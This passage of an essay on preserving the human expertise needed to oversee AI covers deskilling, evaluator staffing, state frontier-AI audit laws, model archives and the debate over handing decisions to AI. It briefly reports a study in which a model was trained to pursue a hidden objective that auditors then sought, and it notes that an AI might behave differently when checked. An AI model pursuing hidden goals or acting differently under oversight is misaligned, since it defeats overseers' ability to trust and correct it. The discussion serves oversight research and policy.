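Rohde describes a process that starts with "capability masking", in which managers see plausible AI output and conclude that the machine has replaced the skill needed to produce it. They then hire fewer beginners. The resulting shortage of experienced staff appears years later, when it is hard to trace to that decision.

Rohde wants firms to keep or increase junior hiring in teams that use AI heavily, and to set aside time for checking the AI's output. Governments could make employers disclose large AI-related job cuts and their spending on training, and could favour suppliers that maintain apprenticeships. Employers would pay for most of this, and taxpayers would pay some of it through higher prices on government contracts.

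A firm may not want to train someone a rival can then hire. Ide's model implies that public money for experts who take on novices would reduce this problem. A protected post can still be worthless if the junior spends all day approving AI output, and counting posts would not reveal this. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* argues that newcomers need hard cases, so a funder should ask which cases each junior handled and how many juniors later qualified to work alone. Rohde suggests asking whether the number of people who genuinely understand an organisation's systems is rising or falling.

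The evidence for the whole process is thin, because Rohde combined other people's studies and did not measure it directly. Some of those studies point the other way. Teams with good engineering practices often reported getting more done with AI, and a trial by GitHub, which sells a coding assistant, found modest improvements in code quality. Rohde draws a historical comparison with American federal agencies, which still run essential systems in old languages such as COBOL and struggle to find staff who know them. Those systems outlasted their experts because the agencies did not replace the software. AI models change much faster, but the software they write could stay in use for just as long.

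### Assessing what a deployment removes

Before handing a task to AI, an organisation could write down which human abilities this would put at risk. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* proposes a review of five capacities: setting goals, giving reasons for a decision, challenging it, refusing or redesigning the system, and taking part in the shared work through which people learn judgement. The review would also record who gains and who loses the chance to learn. A teacher who generates examples with AI still has to judge whether they suit the class, while a student may use the same system to avoid the effort that develops such judgement.

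A hospital about to introduce AI for colonoscopies would list detecting adenomas unaided as a skill at risk. It would record its doctors' current detection rate, decide who would keep practising without the tool, and set a date to measure the rate again. It would pay for the assessment, and the second measurement would show whether its prediction had been too optimistic.

Such assessments could easily become paperwork that nobody reads. They could also miss losses that build up through many sensible decisions, as when a teacher with a large class, a manager with too many meetings and an overworked public office each delegate one more task. To catch these losses, a professional body could review the combined effect of such decisions on a whole occupation every few years.

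An assessment would carry more weight if it limited what the AI was allowed to do. Bosch and colleagues propose an "alignment hypothesis", which holds that trustworthy use depends on whether the authority an organisation gives to AI matches the organisation's ability to support that authority. Too much authority creates risk, and too many safeguards around a minor tool create needless friction. For example, if only two people at a power company could diagnose a fault in its control system, a regulator might let an AI agent recommend changes but not carry them out. The hypothesis comes from 18 interviews, and Bosch and colleagues leave testing it to later research.

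### A permanent expert staff in government

A government cannot check a developer's account of its models without experts of its own. Britain already employs such experts at its AI Security Institute. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers, who will each pay a share of the cost.

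Keeping such an office staffed takes more recruits than its size suggests. Suppose a public body needs 40 qualified evaluators and loses 15% of its staff every year. Training takes two years, trainees leave at the same rate as evaluators, and 80% of those who complete the course pass the final examination. The body has to replace six evaluators a year (15% of 40). Out of 100 recruits, about 72 stay for two years and 58 qualify, so the number it must recruit each year is

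6 / (0.85² × 0.8) ≈ 10.4

The table shows how this changes with the rate of loss and the length of training. The last column gives the number of trainees just after the year's recruits arrive.

| Staff lost each year | Years of training | Evaluators to replace each year | Recruits needed each year | Trainees in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 15% | 2 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| 15% | 3 | 6 | 12 | 31 |
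| 30% | 2 | 12 | 31 | 52 |

Doubling the rate of loss from 15% to 30% triples the number of recruits needed, because more evaluators leave and fewer trainees stay long enough to replace them. Raising pay to keep people could therefore be cheaper than constant recruitment. If each trainee also takes up one day a week of an evaluator's time, 19 trainees take up the time of about four full-time evaluators.

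At an assumed $400,000 per person, the 40 evaluators and 19 trainees would cost about $24 million a year, shared among several companies. New York counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the full cost would be less than 5% of any such company's revenue.

A recruitment freeze reduces the number of qualified evaluators only after a delay. If the body hired nobody for one year, it would still have 40 evaluators for the next two years, and then the number would drop to 34. After a three-year freeze it would fall to about 25, and five years of normal intake would bring it back only to 33. Legislators who look only at the number of qualified staff would see the damage too late, so the body should also publish how many trainees it has in each year of the course.

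The main objection to a permanent staff of evaluators is that their skills could go out of date. Companies pay more and see the newest models first, so a career official could fall behind within a year or two. Working inside a company for a few months would help, since Collins found that skills of this kind spread through contact with people who have them. But it would also tempt evaluators to go easy on a possible future employer. A waiting period before they could take such a job would reduce the temptation, though it might put off applicants. The body would still need regular tests of whether its staff could find faults in current models, because headcounts would not show whether their skills were up to date.

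### Auditors and the new state laws

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same core rules for frontier developers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York took its $500 million threshold from California's law.

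Only Illinois requires independent audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers will have to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from disclosure by developers to verification by third parties. New York's legislators considered a similar rule but left it out of the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

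The Illinois audits begin in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that auditors will see unredacted material and report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer pays for the audit, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the fee cannot depend on the result.

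An auditor may still be lenient to win next year's contract. A state could prevent this by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy like New York's. It could also have a different firm repeat some of the audits, which would reveal careless ones. Finding enough auditors would be harder, because most people who have built frontier models work for the companies under audit. A developer may also pass a compliance audit by following a weak framework.

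These laws are mainly about documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and New York uses the same definition. New York's law requires developers to review the framework every year, report critical incidents within 72 hours, and normally send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally. If they remove sensitive details from a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. They must also name three people officials can contact, but do not have to show that any of them understands the model.

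Someone has to understand a model to write an honest assessment of its risks. But an assessment that an AI model wrote and a lawyer signed might look much the same.

Two rules come closer to requiring understanding. Latham & Watkins reports that auditors in Illinois need "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in frontier safety. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither rule requires anyone to train the next generation of overseers. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that rules for nuclear waste repositories had a similar gap, because they required records but not the ability to use them.

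### Archives that someone can run

Preserving a model's weights is cheap. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That may not be long by the standards of an archive. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) mentions that Anthropic went public in November 2026, and listed companies are often short-lived. An acquirer might honour the commitment, but a public archive with its own copy would not have to rely on that.

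An archive would be useful long after a developer retired a model. If a hospital still ran software that an old model had written, investigators could restart the model to check whether it tended to make a certain kind of mistake. Students could practise on it without access to a company's latest secrets. To run the model, the archive would also need its code, suitable chips, records of its training, and people who knew how to put them together. Developers could pay to deposit each model, and the state could pay for upkeep after a developer closed.

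Outsiders could test the archive, just as they could test a repository's essential records. Every year they would try to restart an old model and reproduce a set of recorded answers without help from the model's original engineers.

Frontier weights would attract thieves, which is a good reason to keep them offline and let researchers use them only on site. The risk of theft should fall as freely available models overtake the archived ones. A more basic objection is that storing a model nobody can explain preserves no understanding of it, but it does preserve the chance to study the model again with better tools. Researchers could not recover a model's full training history from its weights, so archivists should give priority to the training records.

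### Making models easier to understand

Better interpretability would reduce the skill overseers need. In Henrich's model, a skill that is easier to learn can survive with far fewer learners. Nobody has measured how far this applies to overseeing AI, but easier oversight could plausibly survive with fewer learners too. A tool that let an ordinary engineer find a fault in an AI model would protect oversight against the loss of a few specialists.

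Engineers can also make the system around a model easier to check. One consultant told Bosch and his co-authors about a customer who wanted an underwater vehicle to operate by itself at the press of a button. The consultant thought engineers would have to break the job into 250 parts that they could test. This limits how much an overseer has to examine at once, though it does not explain the model inside any part.

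Companies have a commercial reason to pay for research that helps them fix their products, but less reason to pay for research that might show a profitable model to be unsafe, so governments would have to fund some of the latter. One way to test the methods this research produces is to hide a fault in a model and ask researchers to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. The experiment supports giving outside evaluators access to weights and training data, but it involved only four teams and one planted objective, so it cannot show how often investigators would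 find a fault that arose by accident.

Critics can object that this research always trails the newest models. If AI speeds up the research, it may also produce explanations that few people can follow. Funders could respond by testing whether each method works on a model its inventors have never seen and whether people outside the original team can learn to use it.

### AI as the keeper of knowledge

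All these proposals take time and money, and they may be unnecessary if AI can preserve the knowledge itself. In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Fondacaro (2026) responds to a *New York Times* column in which Ezra Klein worried about the frontier of science passing from human minds to machines. Klein's father is a mathematician, and OpenAI's systems solved the central problems of his field in an afternoon. Fondacaro accepts that this is a loss for people at the edge of human knowledge, but points out that most people already live in a world that others understand for them.

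People have also given up mental work before without becoming less capable overall. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) note that writing and computers led people to reorganise and specialise their thinking. They regard "unstructured delegation" as the danger, rather than deskilling itself. Their remedies include making AI systems justify their answers, state their uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

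AI has some advantages over any human custodian. A stored model remains available after human experts retire, and it could teach the twentieth cohort of students the same material as the first, avoiding the repeated copying errors in Henrich's model. It can answer questions at any hour, as GPT-6 Astra did for Dana Moshkovitz. AI can also check far more than people can. Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof, and a large company could not have people review everything its agents do, so a rule that people must oversee AI without using AI would already be unworkable.

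If an AI model teaches people how it works, someone has to be able to check its explanations. A student who relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did a sum would have learned a correct way to add, but would have been wrong about how the model did it. Later models may explain themselves better, but their users would need some way to check whether they do.

Fondacaro's comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the existing division of labour depends on some people understanding each subject. A patient who knows no medicine can get a second opinion from another doctor, and a court can question both doctors. If only machines understood medicine, the second opinion would come from another model, which might make the same mistakes.

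Overseers can check an AI's explanations without having all of its knowledge. Suppose they examine 500 explanations chosen at random and find no serious mistakes. If they would recognise every serious mistake, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all the AI's explanations are seriously wrong. That limit rises to 1.2% if they would notice only half of the mistakes, and to 6% if they would notice only one in ten. The same sample therefore gives much less assurance as overseers lose skill, and the only way to estimate their skill is to test them on mistakes that someone has already identified. The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

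*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* argues that even if AI carried out every task perfectly once given a goal, people would still have to choose between goals, such as faster traffic and safer streets, and those affected would need to understand enough to object. This argument supports giving many people a modest understanding, but it does not show that anyone must be able to do the AI's technical work. Checking AI for errors would require deep skill, though from fewer people.

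*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a political reason for people to stay involved. It argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Keeping a few hundred evaluators would not solve that problem, because they would be a tiny part of the economy. But citizens who wanted to resist such a change would need someone who could tell them what the AI systems were doing.

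The strongest argument for using AI to preserve knowledge therefore supports using it as a teacher and monitor while people keep the ability to test it. How many people that takes depends on how good the tests are, and nobody has worked out a reliable number.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and they see handing authority to AI as similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that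 people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman's colleague Dean Ball had already given a lecture criticising what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball saying that people in the industry shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), stating that the views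 were his own.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that he distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

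The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but some tasks affect who is in control. Amodei's examples of tasks include writing software from start to finish. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September. If that code trains or monitors the next model, people who cannot check the code have lost some control over AI, even though nobody has given AI any political authority. Amodei accepts part of this concern and says people should supervise AI meaningfully when it helps build its successors.

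When outcomes are frequent and visible, a good record can justify handing a decision to an AI even if few people understand how it decides. Regulators can count crashes per mile for self-driving cars, for example, without understanding how the software steers. But overseers have to examine the work itself if failures are rare or take years to appear. Self-driving cars are therefore a poor guide to overseeing attempts to build a safe superintelligence, because a similar statistic would require many failures, and even one might be too many.

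Both sides in the dispute say they want people to stay in control. The publicly reported exchange was mostly about whether people should have the final decision, and much less about how they would stay competent to make it. In September, Altman had warned the United Nations Security Council that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". A person who has the legal power to overrule an AI system but cannot tell when it is wrong can only accept its advice or reject it blindly.

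A society can also take a decision back from AI more easily if it still has people who can do the work. The US Navy restored celestial navigation easily because it still had officers who had learned it. A government that handed a decision to AI could keep that choice reversible by continuing to train some people in the work and letting them make the decision unaided often enough to show that they still could.
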